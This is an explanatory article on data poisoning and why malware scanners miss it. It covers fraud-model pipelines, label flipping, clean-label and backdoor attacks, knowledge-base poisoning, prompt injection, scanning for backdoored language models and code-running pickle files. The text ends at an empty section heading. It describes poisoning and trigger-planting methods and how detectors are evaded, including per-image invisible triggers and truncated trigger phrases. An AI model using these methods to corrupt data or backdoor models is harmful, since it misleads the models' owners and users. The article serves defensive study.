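# Data poisoning and malware defence: how to secure the data that AI systems learn from

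## How data reaches a model, and what a malware scanner checks

A machine-learning model is software whose behaviour comes more from examples than from rules a programmer wrote. Banks use such models to catch fraudulent payments, mail services use them to filter spam, and chatbots run on very large ones. Anyone who can change the examples can therefore change the behaviour, and doing this on purpose is called *data poisoning*. Antivirus scanners protect the same computers against harmful programs. Whether they also protect the data depends on what they examine and on how data gets into a model. An organisation's *data pipeline* is the series of steps by which it collects, labels, cleans and stores data and feeds it to a model, in training or in use.

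### From a card payment to a fraud model

For example, a customer might pay 250 euros in an electronics shop with a card from a bank that retrains its fraud model every week on labelled card payments. The record begins at the shop's terminal, which queries the card issuer's server to check the PIN, the card's status and the balance. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of a free online textbook, describes the rest of a typical system. Rules written by investigators block the most obvious frauds. If a payment passes, the bank's software adds context, such as the customer's average spending, the number of payments that day and the location of earlier purchases. The fraud model uses all this to score the payment, and investigators look into the payments with the highest scores.

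A *feature* is a measured property that the model uses as input. The demonstration model in the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline fraud detection system* has fifteen: the amount, whether the payment fell at night, whether it fell on a weekend, and twelve figures on the customer's and the terminal's activity over one, seven and thirty days. The comparison model in *SR-Fraud* (2026), a paper on payment fraud, has more than a hundred.

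The *label* is the answer attached to a training example, which the model learns to reproduce. Here it is 1 for fraud and 0 for genuine. Features come directly from the bank's systems, but somebody has to find out the label. Investigators phone the cardholder and record the verdict, or a customer notices a strange payment and complains. Investigators can check only a few alerts a day, and the current model's scores strongly influence which ones they check, so each model affects the labelled examples that its successor gets.

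Labels also arrive late, and sources differ on how late. The *Fraud Detection Handbook* leaves one week between the last training payment and the first test payment because it expects most feedback to be in by then, though it notes that some frauds stay hidden for months. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports much longer delays at the payment company Ant International. Of the fraud labels that had come in by late October for payments made in April and May 2026, about 66% arrived within 30 days and 94% within 90. The difference is probably due to where the labels come from. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) separates the labels that investigators produce from those that come through escalations, which are often much slower. Han and colleagues counted chargebacks (payments that a bank reverses after the cardholder disputes them) and fraud that banks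 reported, both of which would be among the slower labels.

If a bank retrains weekly and treats every payment without a complaint as genuine, it will label some recent frauds as genuine in its training data, even when no attacker has tampered with the data.

Before training, the bank cleans the records. It removes duplicates and broken entries, turns categories and timestamps into numbers, and drops columns that the model should not learn from. *SR-Fraud*, for instance, leaves out identifiers and every field filled in only after the outcome, since such a field would reveal what the model is supposed to predict. The cleaned table then stays in a database until the next training run.

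How often models are retrained varies. *SR-Fraud* includes a version of its comparison model that retrains monthly, to mirror practice in production. *ChequeMark* (2026), on fraud in business deposits, proposes using twelve months of labelled data for each retraining run and having the responsible staff approve each run beforehand. It also warns that frequent retraining can make a model worse. Its retraining pipeline has not been built yet. Weekly retraining is fairly frequent by comparison, but the stages are the same.

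### Training and testing

Training means choosing the model's *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside it, so as to reduce its error on the examples. In the notation of the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection*, a model $h$ with parameters $\theta$ turns the features $x$ of a payment into a prediction $h(x,\theta)$, and a loss function $L$ measures how far the prediction lies from the label $y$. Over $n$ examples, training looks for

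$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i,\, h(x_i,\theta)\big).$$

This expression uses labels in place of what really happened to each payment. If a label is wrong, the procedure fits the wrong answer exactly as it would have fitted the right one.

A small example shows where a model's rules come from. The Fraud Detection Handbook trains a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a short series of yes-or-no comparisons, on one week of simulated payments: 67,240 of them, 598 fraudulent. Its authors had built the simulation so that every payment above 220 was a fraud. The tree ended up with a threshold of 218.67, close but slightly off, and two genuine payments landed on the wrong side of it. No programmer chose 218.67. It fell out of the examples, and other examples would have put it somewhere else. (The 250-euro purchase in the electronics shop would count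 as fraud under this tree, which is absurd as banking but handy as an illustration.)

Developers keep some examples, called the *test set*, out of training to estimate how a model will do on new cases. In the Handbook's example, the test set consists of 58,264 payments from a later week, 385 of them fraudulent. Because frauds are so rare, a model that called every payment genuine would be right more than 99% of the time but catch no fraud. Fraud teams therefore count how many frauds are among the payments the model scores highest, or give errors on fraud extra weight in training.

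According to *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), developers usually put a model into use if it does well enough on the test set, because they assume it will do as well on other data. That assumption depends on the test set being sound. The bank's test set comes from the same pipeline as its training set, with labels from the same investigators and customers. The new model then scores the coming week's payments, which become the next round of examples once they are labelled.

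### How a language model's pipeline differs

A language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, needs far more text than any staff could read. Its developers usually start with a web crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and copies what it finds. Filtering programs then remove duplicates, spam and text that looks too poor to be useful, while people inspect samples at most.

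In *pretraining*, the model's first and largest round of training, it learns to predict the next word or piece of a word across this whole collection. Nobody has to label the data, because the text itself contains the answer. *Post-training* then shapes the model into an assistant or agent, using much smaller collections of sample answers, judgments about which of two answers is better, and tasks whose results a program can check. Developers of other models have adopted the same two steps. Han and colleagues pretrained their payment model on 24.5 million unlabelled histories, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on each business's fraud labels.

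Pretraining is expensive, so many organisations download a pretrained model and fine-tune it on their own data, or pay another firm to do the training. Cinà and colleagues treat both as ordinary options. Either way, the organisation depends on a pipeline it has never inspected. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned, stored as a file. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), written for the Atlantic Council think tank, counts them as a data component to protect in their own right, alongside the training and test data.

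Documents can also reach a language model while people are using it. A company's assistant may search a folder of manuals and add the relevant passages to the model's input along with the employee's question. The answer depends on those passages, so an edit to a manual can change answers within hours, without any training or change to the model's parameters.

Ordinary computer security tries to keep outsiders away with firewalls, passwords and encryption. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, point out that people who build datasets often let outsiders in by collecting material from anonymous, unverified sources on the web. The bank is less exposed than a web crawler, but anyone with a card, including a fraudster, can add a payment to its records.

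### What malware defence examines

The *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2013, defines malware as a program that someone secretly inserts into another program to destroy data, run intrusive software or otherwise undermine the victim's systems. Malware may not look like a program. A macro virus, for example, travels in a text document and uses the small programming language built into many word processors.

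The oldest way to find such programs is to compare files with known specimens. A *malware signature* is a byte pattern or rule that a scanner uses to recognise known malicious software. *Body-based Signature Content Format*, part of the manual for the open-source scanner ClamAV, describes the common type as a fragment of the malware's body, written as a string of hexadecimal digits, with wildcards where the bytes may vary. Signatures of this type are matched only against the file's content.

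A malware signature can also be a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a different one, so people use hashes to check whether a file has changed. This exactness is a weakness for catching malware, because a hash-based signature stops matching once a single byte of the file changes, as ClamAV's *File hash signatures* warns.

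NIST concluded in 2013 that antivirus products, which mainly looked for characteristics of known malware, were very good at finding it but less good at detecting malware that an attacker had customised for one victim. Vendors have since added a good deal to their products. Microsoft's documentation of Defender, its antivirus product, lists sixteen engines, half of them on the user's computer and half in Microsoft's cloud. The documentation is a vendor's account of its own product and gives no error rates, but it clearly describes what each engine examines.

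Some engines apply rules about suspicious structure, which can flag a file that resembles known malware without matching it exactly. These engines still examine the file as it is stored on disk. A typical warning sign is a section whose bytes look random, which often means somebody has compressed or encrypted a program to hide it.

A determined attacker can disguise a file's appearance, so other engines run the file and check its behaviour, such as which files it changes or which servers it contacts. Defender's emulation engine imitates a computer closely enough for a packed program to unpack itself, then scans what the program does and what it has left in memory. Files that remain suspicious undergo *detonation*, which means running them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they cannot damage anything outside.

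Malware scanners continue to monitor a program's activity on the real computer after it has started. Defender tracks the sequence of actions each running process takes, searches its memory, and inspects commands before they execute. Security teams can add tools that also monitor network traffic, system logs, and changes to files or settings, which NIST describes under intrusion prevention.

Finally, machine-learned classifiers can use any of these kinds of evidence, and developers train them much as the bank trains its fraud model. Each training example is a file labelled "malicious" or "benign", and its features are properties of the file. *RawMal-TF* (2025) lists the features in EMBER, a widely used public collection for Windows programs. They include header fields, counts of how often each byte value occurs, the names, sizes and permissions of the file's sections, readable strings such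 as web addresses, and the system functions the program calls. The original EMBER covered 1.1 million files, and its makers claimed a detection rate above 92.99% with false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of harmless files, according to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026). Its successor, *EMBER2024* (2025), covers more than 3.2 million files in six formats. Nobody labels millions of files by hand, and developers often get the labels from outside services, so attackers can get into a malware classifier's data pipeline at the same points as any other.

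### Digital signatures and provenance

A *digital signature* is a cryptographic proof of who approved a file and that the file has not changed since. The approver creates it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Digital signatures are unrelated to malware signatures, although ClamAV distributes its malware signatures in a digitally signed container, which Cisco says prevents a malicious third party from modifying them. A digital signature proves only who approved the file and that it is unchanged, so a table full of wrong labels can still have a valid one.

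*Provenance* is the record of where data came from, who changed it and when. For the 250-euro payment, it would name the terminal, the investigator who entered the label and the cleaning program that rewrote the row, each with a date. *ChequeMark* proposes a model registry that would store each model's version number, training date, settings and test results, but the proposal doesn't include a record of which payments were used in training or who labelled them.

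## What data poisoning is, and what it is not

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data that a model learns from or retrieves, to change the model's behaviour. Data is corrupted, in this sense, when someone makes it differ from what the pipeline's owner believes it to be. An attacker can do that by editing examples, changing their labels, or adding or deleting records.

Published definitions are often narrower. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, counts only inserting or modifying training samples as data poisoning. That wording leaves out deletion, as well as documents that a finished model consults while in use.

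### The attacker's problem and the learner's problem

A poisoner works one level above training, choosing examples so that the parameters training finds are the ones the poisoner wants. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than a hundred papers, write this as two nested problems:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L(\mathcal{V}, \mathcal{M}, \theta^\star) \quad \text{such that} \quad \theta^\star \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}, \mathcal{M}, \theta).$$

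The part after "such that" is ordinary training. $\mathcal{D}$ is the clean training data, $\mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}$ is the corrupted data, and $\cup$ combines them into one training set. $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $\theta$ its parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ the training error, and $\theta^\star$ the parameters that training produces.

The first part describes the attacker. $\delta$ is the set of changes the attacker makes to the examples under their control, and $\Delta$ is the range of changes open to them, for instance only those too small for a person to notice. $\mathcal{V}$ is a batch of clean examples kept out of training. The attacker tries to make $L$, the finished model's error on that batch, as large as possible without changing $\theta$ directly.

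The decision tree in the *Fraud Detection Handbook* classifies payments above a threshold of 218.67 as fraud. Suppose an insider changes the label to "genuine" on every payment between 220 and 300 in the training table. Here $\delta$ is the list of changed labels and $\theta$ is the threshold. Retraining would move the threshold to somewhere near 300, where the labels now switch, and a 250-euro purchase with a stolen card would pass. The training program would still be working correctly, but when tested on correctly labelled payments, the tree would miss the frauds between 220 and 300. Those misses are the attacker's gain $L$. Changing labels while leaving the features alone is called *label flipping*.

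Many attackers want errors only in certain cases. For them Cinà and colleagues change the first line to

$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L(\mathcal{V}, \mathcal{M}, \theta^\star) + L(\mathcal{V}_t, \mathcal{M}, \theta^\star),$$

where $\mathcal{V}_t$ holds the targeted cases. The first term keeps the model accurate on everything else, so that nobody gets suspicious. The second makes sense only if the cases in $\mathcal{V}_t$ carry the wrong answers the attacker is hoping for, and Goldblum and colleagues write that label out explicitly in their version.

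Solving these problems exactly is hard, because the attacker has to train a model to find out what any given $\delta$ achieves. Even for label flips alone, finding the most damaging set is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that stays fast as the dataset grows. The early attacks on simple models needed an exact solution of the training problem. For neural networks, researchers imitate a few steps of training and work backwards from the result, or use shortcuts that avoid the nested problem. This difficulty doesn't protect against cruder attackers, such as the insider at the bank, who didn't need to solve an optimisation problem.

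The formula defines a successful attack by the trained model's behaviour, regardless of how unusual the data looks. It doesn't cover deletion, because it only adds corrupted data to a fixed clean set. To include deletion, we would have to replace $\mathcal{D}$ with whatever the attacker leaves of it.

### What attackers want

Some attackers simply want the model to fail. Researchers call this *indiscriminate* or *availability* poisoning, and according to Vassilev and colleagues, ordinary monitoring of accuracy usually reveals it. One exception, included in the survey by Cinà and colleagues, is "sponge" poisoning, which slows the model down without changing its answers.

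*Targeted* poisoning causes errors only on chosen cases, such as payments at one shop. The target may be a single photograph or a group of people or products. A random test set will probably contain few or none of the chosen cases, so the model can still pass its usual test.

A *backdoor* is learned behaviour that appears only when a particular pattern, the *trigger*, is present in the input. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) sets two conditions for a backdoor attack. Training on the altered data must make the model respond to the trigger, and it must not noticeably change the model's performance on clean inputs. In the paper's example, an attacker pastes a small red square onto a few training pictures and labels them all "dog". The trained model still recognises a horse in a clean picture, but it answers "dog" if someone adds the red square to that picture.

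An attacker needs more access to use a backdoor than to achieve the other aims of poisoning, because someone has to put the trigger into a later input as well as into the training data. Attackers often have this access. For example, a fraudster who has planted a trigger in a bank's training data can include it in the details of their next payment.

### What attackers can change

The insider who flips labels needs write access to the bank's table. A fraudster with only a card can choose the amounts and hours of their own payments, but not the label, which comes from an investigator or the cardholder. Vassilev and colleagues call this restriction a *label limit*.

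An attacker under that restriction can still use *clean-label poisoning*, in which every label looks correct to a human reviewer. Cinà and colleagues explain it with pictures of dogs and parrots. The attacker wants a model to mistake one particular photograph of a dog for a parrot. They take a parrot picture and alter its pixels slightly, so that it still looks like a parrot but the network's internal description of it comes close to that of the dog. In symbols, they look for

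$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(z)\|_2^2,$$

where $x$ is the parrot picture, $z$ the dog picture, $\delta$ the slight alteration, and $\phi$ the part of a pretrained network that turns a picture into a list of numbers. The double bars measure the distance between two such lists. A reviewer sees a parrot labelled "parrot" and approves it. A developer who then fine-tunes the network on the approved pictures gets a model that puts the dog among the parrots.

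This shortcut relies on $\phi$ staying unchanged. If fine-tuning also changes that part of the network, the two descriptions become less similar and the attack can fail. Later clean-label attacks go back to approximating the nested problem, which takes far more computing but also works on models trained from scratch.

Outsiders can poison data most easily by adding records, since anyone can publish a web page or open an account on a review site. Removing records usually takes an insider. If someone deletes all the confirmed frauds at one card terminal, a model trained on the remaining records may well treat that terminal as safe. Checking those records one by one wouldn't reveal the deletion, because each of them is true.

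### Neighbouring faults

Several other faults can produce the same wrong answers, and they need different repairs.

| Fault | What changes | When | Where the harm resides | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training examples, their labels, or documents the model consults | Before a training run; for consulted documents, at any time | In the data, and after training also in the parameters | Removing or correcting the data, then retraining; for a consulted document, correcting it is enough |
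| Malware in a model file | The file, which now contains harmful code | Before somebody loads the file | In the file, then on the computer that ran it | Deleting the file and cleaning the computer |
| Direct tampering with weights | The learned numbers themselves | During or after training | In the parameters | Restoring a trusted copy of the weights |
| Inputs crafted to fool a finished model | A single input | In use | In the input, together with a weakness the model already had | Rejecting the input; reducing the weakness takes further training |
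| Prompt injection | Text that a language model reads | In use | In that text, as long as it is part of the input | Removing the text |
| Data drift | The world, while the model stays the same | Gradually after training | In the gap between old examples and new cases | Retraining on recent data |
| Honest labelling mistakes | Labels, by accident | During labelling | In the labels, then in the parameters | Correcting the labels and retraining |

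Data poisoning and tampering with weights are easy to confuse because both can leave the same backdoor. Cinà and colleagues note that attackers have planted backdoors through the data, the weights and the error measure used in training. An owner who finds a backdoor therefore still has to work out how it got there. Restoring last month's copy of the model solves the problem if somebody edited the weights. If somebody poisoned the data, the old copy may help for a while, but the backdoor will return when the model is next retrained on the same data.

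The term *model poisoning* adds to the confusion. Vassilev and colleagues use it both for direct changes to a model's parameters and for malicious code that suppliers add to a model. Most people would call that code malware, and a scanner has some chance of detecting it, so it is worth checking which sense of "poisoned model" a report uses.

Crafted inputs can look exactly like triggers. A printed sticker may make an unpoisoned traffic-sign classifier misread a stop sign because the attacker has found a pattern that happens to confuse it. An identical-looking sticker may work on another classifier only because somebody taught it that pattern in training. Cleaning the training data would help only the second classifier.

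Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stretch of text. An attacker who can write into that material can therefore add their own instructions. The attack does not change the model's parameters, and the model behaves normally again once the injected text is gone.

Drift happens without an attacker, but retraining, the usual remedy, gives attackers a chance to poison the data. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors for attacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on recent sensor readings because a plant's normal behaviour shifts over time. An attacker can imitate the readings of corrupted sensors during the retraining period, so that the retrained detector classifies them as normal and later misses the real attack.

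### Hard cases

**Artists can alter their images to spoil scraping.** *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for doing this to text-to-image models. A cruder method is to pair captions about dogs with pictures of cats, so that a model trained on enough pairs draws a cat when asked for a dog. This took 500 to 1,000 pairs, and a filter could easily catch them. The tool instead changes how the model represents a picture internally, while people still see a picture that matches its caption. This cut the number needed to about 100. The damage also spreads to related ideas, so poisoning "fantasy art" affects "dragon" too.

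All four elements are present, so this is data poisoning. The artist has every right to change their own picture, but the definition doesn't depend on who owns it. Shan and colleagues call Nightshade an attack and also propose it as a defence against companies that ignore requests not to scrape. Goldblum and colleagues likewise include tools that alter face photographs to defeat facial recognition.

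The disagreement is about who counts as the adversary, a term in Vassilev and colleagues' definition. A company training on scraped art and the artist who made it would each name the other. A better objection to Nightshade than the name is that it is meant to change the base model for everybody, including users who never scraped anything. An earlier tool, Glaze, instead interferes with people who fine-tune their own copy of a model to imitate one artist.

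An artist who puts a large visible watermark across a picture to discourage theft is not poisoning data. The watermark may end up in a model's training data and even in its output, but the artist did not add it to change the model.

**A firm that floods the web with praise of itself** is poisoning data only if it corrupts that data. Praise on the firm's own website is advertising and looks like it. A thousand reviews by invented customers misrepresent who is speaking, and if the firm writes them to influence a model, it is poisoning the model's data. The closest parallel in the literature is the use of fake accounts to rate products so that a shop's recommendation system will promote one of them, which Goldblum and colleagues treat as poisoning.

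A firm that publishes thousands of signed, truthful pages purely so that web crawlers will collect them is harder to classify. Together, the pages may give a false idea of how much people care about the firm. Under the definition used here, this is poisoning only if the firm disguises where the pages come from. The definition in Vassilev and colleagues requires that an adversary control part of the training data, but does not mention disguise or falsehood. One could reasonably argue that this firm meets that definition.

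**A careless labeller** does not poison data, because the last element, an intention to influence what the model learns, is missing. Somebody who mislabels payments because they are tired has made a mistake, and Vassilev and colleagues leave such non-adversarial flaws outside their taxonomy. An investigator who closes alerts unread to meet a quota comes closer to poisoning, since they know that some labels will be wrong, but they still have no interest in what the model learns.

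A wrong label has the same effect on training whatever the motive behind it, but intent affects which errors end up in the data. Cinà and colleagues report research in which random label flips did far less damage than well-chosen ones could. A bank that tests its defences with random errors is therefore likely to overestimate how well they would work against an attacker.

Suppose someone plants a repair manual with a wrong pressure limit in the knowledge base that a company's AI assistant searches. Under the definition used here, this is poisoning because the model consults the document, even though no training takes place. A definition limited to training would exclude it. Vassilev and colleagues use the phrase "knowledge base poisoning", but they classify it under indirect prompt injection, their term for attacks through material that a model reads while in use.

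Their choice is understandable, since the attacker needs the same access either way, but it hides a difference in how the two attacks can be detected. If a document tells the assistant to recommend a certain supplier, a filter can look for that command. The manual contains only a false number, so somebody who knows the correct limit has to notice it, just as with a false label in a training table.

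A model can have a backdoor that nobody planted. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on ImageNet, a standard image collection, answer "tennis ball" whatever else the picture shows. They remark that most definitions would count this as a backdoor attack. An attacker could use the tennis ball as a trigger, but this is not data poisoning, because nobody corrupted the data.

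### Early history

The first known poisoning attack targeted a malware defence system. Vassilev and colleagues date it to 2006, when Perdisci and colleagues attacked Polygraph, a system that produced signatures for computer worms by looking for regularities in suspicious network traffic. They misled the system by generating traffic with fake regularities.

Two years later Nelson and colleagues turned to SpamBayes, a spam filter that learned from the words in labelled mail. As Goldblum and colleagues describe the attack, the sender fills spam with words that also occur in legitimate messages. These messages are correctly labelled as spam, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam and begins to score legitimate messages as spam too. The sender can take the words from the victim's mail, if they have seen some of it, or from a dictionary. Cinà and colleagues imagine a company that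 puts a competitor's name into such messages until the competitor's real offers land in the spam folder.

In 2012 Biggio and colleagues recast poisoning as the nested problem above and used this formulation to degrade support vector machines, then a common type of classifier. Outside the laboratory, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016, less than a day after release, because users had taught it to make offensive statements. Around the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's filter.

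BadNets, by Gu and colleagues, introduced backdoors in 2017. In its scenario, a customer pays another firm to train an image classifier, and the firm adds a small pattern to some of the training pictures and changes their labels. In the best-known demonstration, a yellow sticker made the classifier classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. The classifier remained accurate on signs without a sticker, so a customer checking it on ordinary pictures would have accepted it. In the same year, Chen and colleagues blended faint patterns into training pictures and showed that an attacker with little knowledge of the model could plant a backdoor through the data alone.

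## Why poisoned data passes a malware scan, and what the scan still catches

The spam that misled SpamBayes was ordinary mail, and the trigger in BadNets was a small pattern in a picture. Neither contained a harmful program, so an antivirus product would have had no reason to stop them. The general argument runs like this:

1. A malware scanner judges a file by what it contains or by what it does when it runs.
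2. A poisoned record contains no code and does nothing when somebody opens it.
3. The harm a record does depends on whether it is true, on the rest of the training data, and on the program that learns from it.
4. A malware scanner examines none of these.
5. A clean scan is therefore no evidence that the data is free of poison.

The first two statements follow from how scanners work and what a training table is. The claim about the source of the harm needs more support, and eight payments are enough to test it.

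### Eight payments and one change

Suppose a bank gives every payment a suspicion score, and a very simple classifier learns from eight past payments. The four legitimate ones scored 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the four frauds scored 6, 7, 8 and 9. The classifier works out the mean score of each class and puts a new payment in whichever class has the nearer mean. The boundary $b$ therefore lies halfway between the mean of the legitimate payments, $m_L$, and the mean of the frauds, $m_F$:

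$$b = \frac{m_L + m_F}{2} = \frac{2.5 + 7.5}{2} = 5.$$

The bank stops a fraudulent payment that scores 5.5 because the score falls on the fraud side. To get the payment through, an attacker only needs to change either the label or a feature in a single record.

| Training data | Legitimate scores | Fraud scores | Means | Boundary | Verdict on 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 2.5 and 7.5 | 5 | Fraud |
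| The 6 relabelled as legitimate | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 7, 8, 9 | 3.2 and 8 | 5.6 | Legitimate |
| The legitimate 4 changed to 9 | 1, 2, 3, 9 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3.75 and 7.5 | 5.625 | Legitimate |

Relabelling the 6 from fraud to legitimate raises both means, because it was the lowest fraud score and becomes the highest legitimate one. Changing the 4 to a 9 changes no labels and raises only the legitimate mean, but the boundary ends up in almost the same place.

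If the bank stores the table as plain text, with 1 for fraud and 0 for legitimate, the relabelling changes one character by a single bit. The file still has eight rows, every score still lies between 1 and 9, and every label is still 0 or 1. A scanner comparing the file with known malware would find no matching fragment, and one applying structural rules would find no compressed or encrypted section. A sandbox would record only a program opening a small table.

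Now suppose the cardholder really had made the payment that scored 6, and an investigator had marked it as fraud by mistake. The same edit would then be a correction. The file doesn't record who made the payment, so the corrected file would be byte-for-byte identical to the poisoned one, and any program that reads only the file has to give both the same result.

Whether an edit does harm also depends on the rest of the data and on the classifier. If the bank had 4,000 legitimate payments with the same mean of 2.5, changing one of them from 4 to 9 would move the boundary by about 0.0006, and the payment scoring 5.5 would still count as fraud. If the classifier used medians instead of means, the original change from 4 to 9 would not move the boundary at all, because the median of 1, 2, 3 and 9 is 2.5, the same as the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Relabelling the 6 would still move a median-based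 boundary, but only to 5.5.

A test result counts as evidence only if it is more likely in one situation than in the other. In odds form, writing "sound" for data that nobody has poisoned:

$$\frac{P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{clean scan})}{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{clean scan})} = \frac{P(\text{poisoned})}{P(\text{sound})} \times \frac{P(\text{clean scan} \mid \text{poisoned})}{P(\text{clean scan} \mid \text{sound})}.$$

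Malware scanners pass almost every plain table of numbers, so the last fraction is about 1. If the bank estimated a 2% chance of poisoning before the scan, its estimate should still be 2% afterwards.

A clean scan of the whole server is weak evidence against only one route, in which an outsider uses malware to break in and reach the table, because the outsider may leave that malware behind. The scan provides no evidence about an insider who logs in with their own password.

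Scanners can also flag good training data. For example, a scanner should flag nearly every file in a collection of malware samples for training a classifier, even if all the labels are correct.

The same distinction applies to finished models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that malware scanning is a first line of defence against malicious code in a model file. But a backdoor in the weights works without such code, so a scan can miss it.

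### Malware signatures, content readers and hashes

Antivirus vendors could catch some poisoned data by writing malware signatures for known examples. The hash of a known poisoned dataset identifies exact copies, and a rule can search for a trigger that an attacker has reused. Cinà and colleagues note that existing defences easily spot a pattern that repeats across many pictures, as the BadNets trigger did.

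An attack by Doan and colleagues avoids repetition by using a program to generate a different, invisible trigger for each poisoned picture, which leaves no common pattern for a rule to match. The attack needs a lot of computing, so attackers short of time or hardware will probably stick to fixed patterns, and signatures would have some value against those.

Label flipping leaves a scanner even less to match. A rule that flagged every payment with a score of 6 and the label "legitimate" would flag honest customers' payments at every bank that used it. NIST found that antivirus products are weaker against malware customised for one victim. Poison is nearly always customised, because its effect depends on the victim's other data.

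Microsoft found that incomplete or corrupted versions of a trigger phrase often activate a language model's backdoor too. In some models, a single token (a word or piece of a word) was enough. A filter that blocks only the exact phrase would miss these versions.

Even a scanner that learns from examples or reads a file's content may miss poisoned data, because the features that malware classifiers use mostly describe programs. A payment table has hardly any of these features, and changing one digit barely changes its byte counts.

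A language model can do more with text. It might notice that an encyclopaedia page gives the wrong capital for a country, or that a caption doesn't fit its picture. But with the eight payments, it could read every row and still couldn't ask the cardholder anything. The bank's complaint records would help because the model could compare them with the labels, but this works only as far as the records are complete and correct.

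Some newer tools do look for poisoning. Microsoft's scanner for backdoored language models, for example, examines the trained model instead of the data. It first gets the model to repeat fragments of text it has memorised, because backdoored models tend to leak the examples that taught them the backdoor. It then searches those fragments for phrases that take over the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, some clean and some with deliberately planted backdoors, and reports few false alarms. The scanner needs access to the model's weights, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. It can find poisoning because it studies how the model behaves, which a malware scanner doesn't do.

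Comparing hashes would reveal even a one-bit change to a file, but a matching hash, like a valid digital signature, doesn't show that the data was true when somebody approved it. Suppose the bank approves the table on Monday and records its hash. If an insider relabels the 6 on Tuesday, the next check will detect the change. But if the insider did it on Sunday, the bank approved a poisoned table, and the hash will match at every later check.

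NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance published in March 2026 by security agencies in eight countries, contains the same warning. Hashes and digital signatures show only that a dataset matches what its source published, so they don't reveal changes made before publication. The guidance lists malware scanning among the measures for AI software. For outside data, it recommends quarantine and automated tests for both malicious content and poisoning, and notes that prevention often works better than detection.

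### Model files that run code

Malware scanning is still useful to people who work with models, because some of the files they download every day can run programs.

The file format of a trained model determines what can happen when somebody loads it. Python, the usual programming language for machine learning, has a built-in format called pickle. According to *Pickle Scanning*, an older documentation page from Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models and datasets, pickle was the default format for weights saved with the machine-learning library PyTorch.

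A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object, and the loading program carries them out in order. Some instructions can fetch a function from a library on the computer and call it with values from the file. This lets the format store almost any object, but the format doesn't restrict which functions a file can name. If a file names a function that executes text as code, anyone who loads the model also runs whatever code the file's author put there, and that code usually has the same access to files and passwords as the person who loaded it.

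Hugging Face scans every file in its repositories for malware whenever somebody saves a change, according to its *Malware Scanning*. *Pickle Scanning* identifies the scanner as ClamAV, which catches many dangerous files but doesn't cover pickle attacks, so a second scan extracts the list of functions and libraries that a pickle file refers to without running the file. Visitors see the list next to the file, with suspicious entries highlighted. Hugging Face warns that this isn't foolproof and that users remain responsible for checking.

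Picklescan, the tool Hugging Face uses, judges such a list by comparing it with known dangerous functions. In CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, a researcher at the security firm ReversingLabs objects that such blacklists can't keep up as new threats appear. *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, explains that the firm's tool Fickling can instead restrict loading to functions on a list of safe ones. This should stop attacks nobody has seen before, though it will probably also reject some harmless models that use an unlisted function.

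Scanning companies also disagree about how to treat code in a model file. JFrog, which scans models for Hugging Face, analyses the code it finds, because code inside weights is not always malicious (Hugging Face, *Third-party scanner*). Protect AI, another Hugging Face partner, treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever its purpose.

That policy affects how to read the company's figures. *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues across 51,700 models. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and many of the flagged models may have had no malicious purpose, but the figures do show that files able to run code are common.

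A more thorough remedy is to stop using formats that can run code. Safetensors, which a Hugging Face developer created, stores weights as plain numbers with a description of how to arrange them. Hugging Face presents it as a secure alternative to pickle and notes that Trail of Bits has audited it. NCSC New Zealand recommends weight-only formats wherever possible, since they rarely have significant drawbacks.

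The safetensors format prevents code from running when someone loads a model's weights, but it doesn't remove a backdoor in the weights themselves. Converting a poisoned model from pickle to safetensors leaves those weights unchanged, so the model will respond to its trigger exactly as before.

Other files in the repository can be dangerous. A model usually comes with configuration files and sometimes with its own Python scripts, which can run if the user allows it. Older formats also remain in use. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (30 July 2026) reported a flaw in a library of image models that let a malicious model file run code on the user's computer. The developers fixed it in version 1.0.26.

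### Packages, dataset loaders and recent cases

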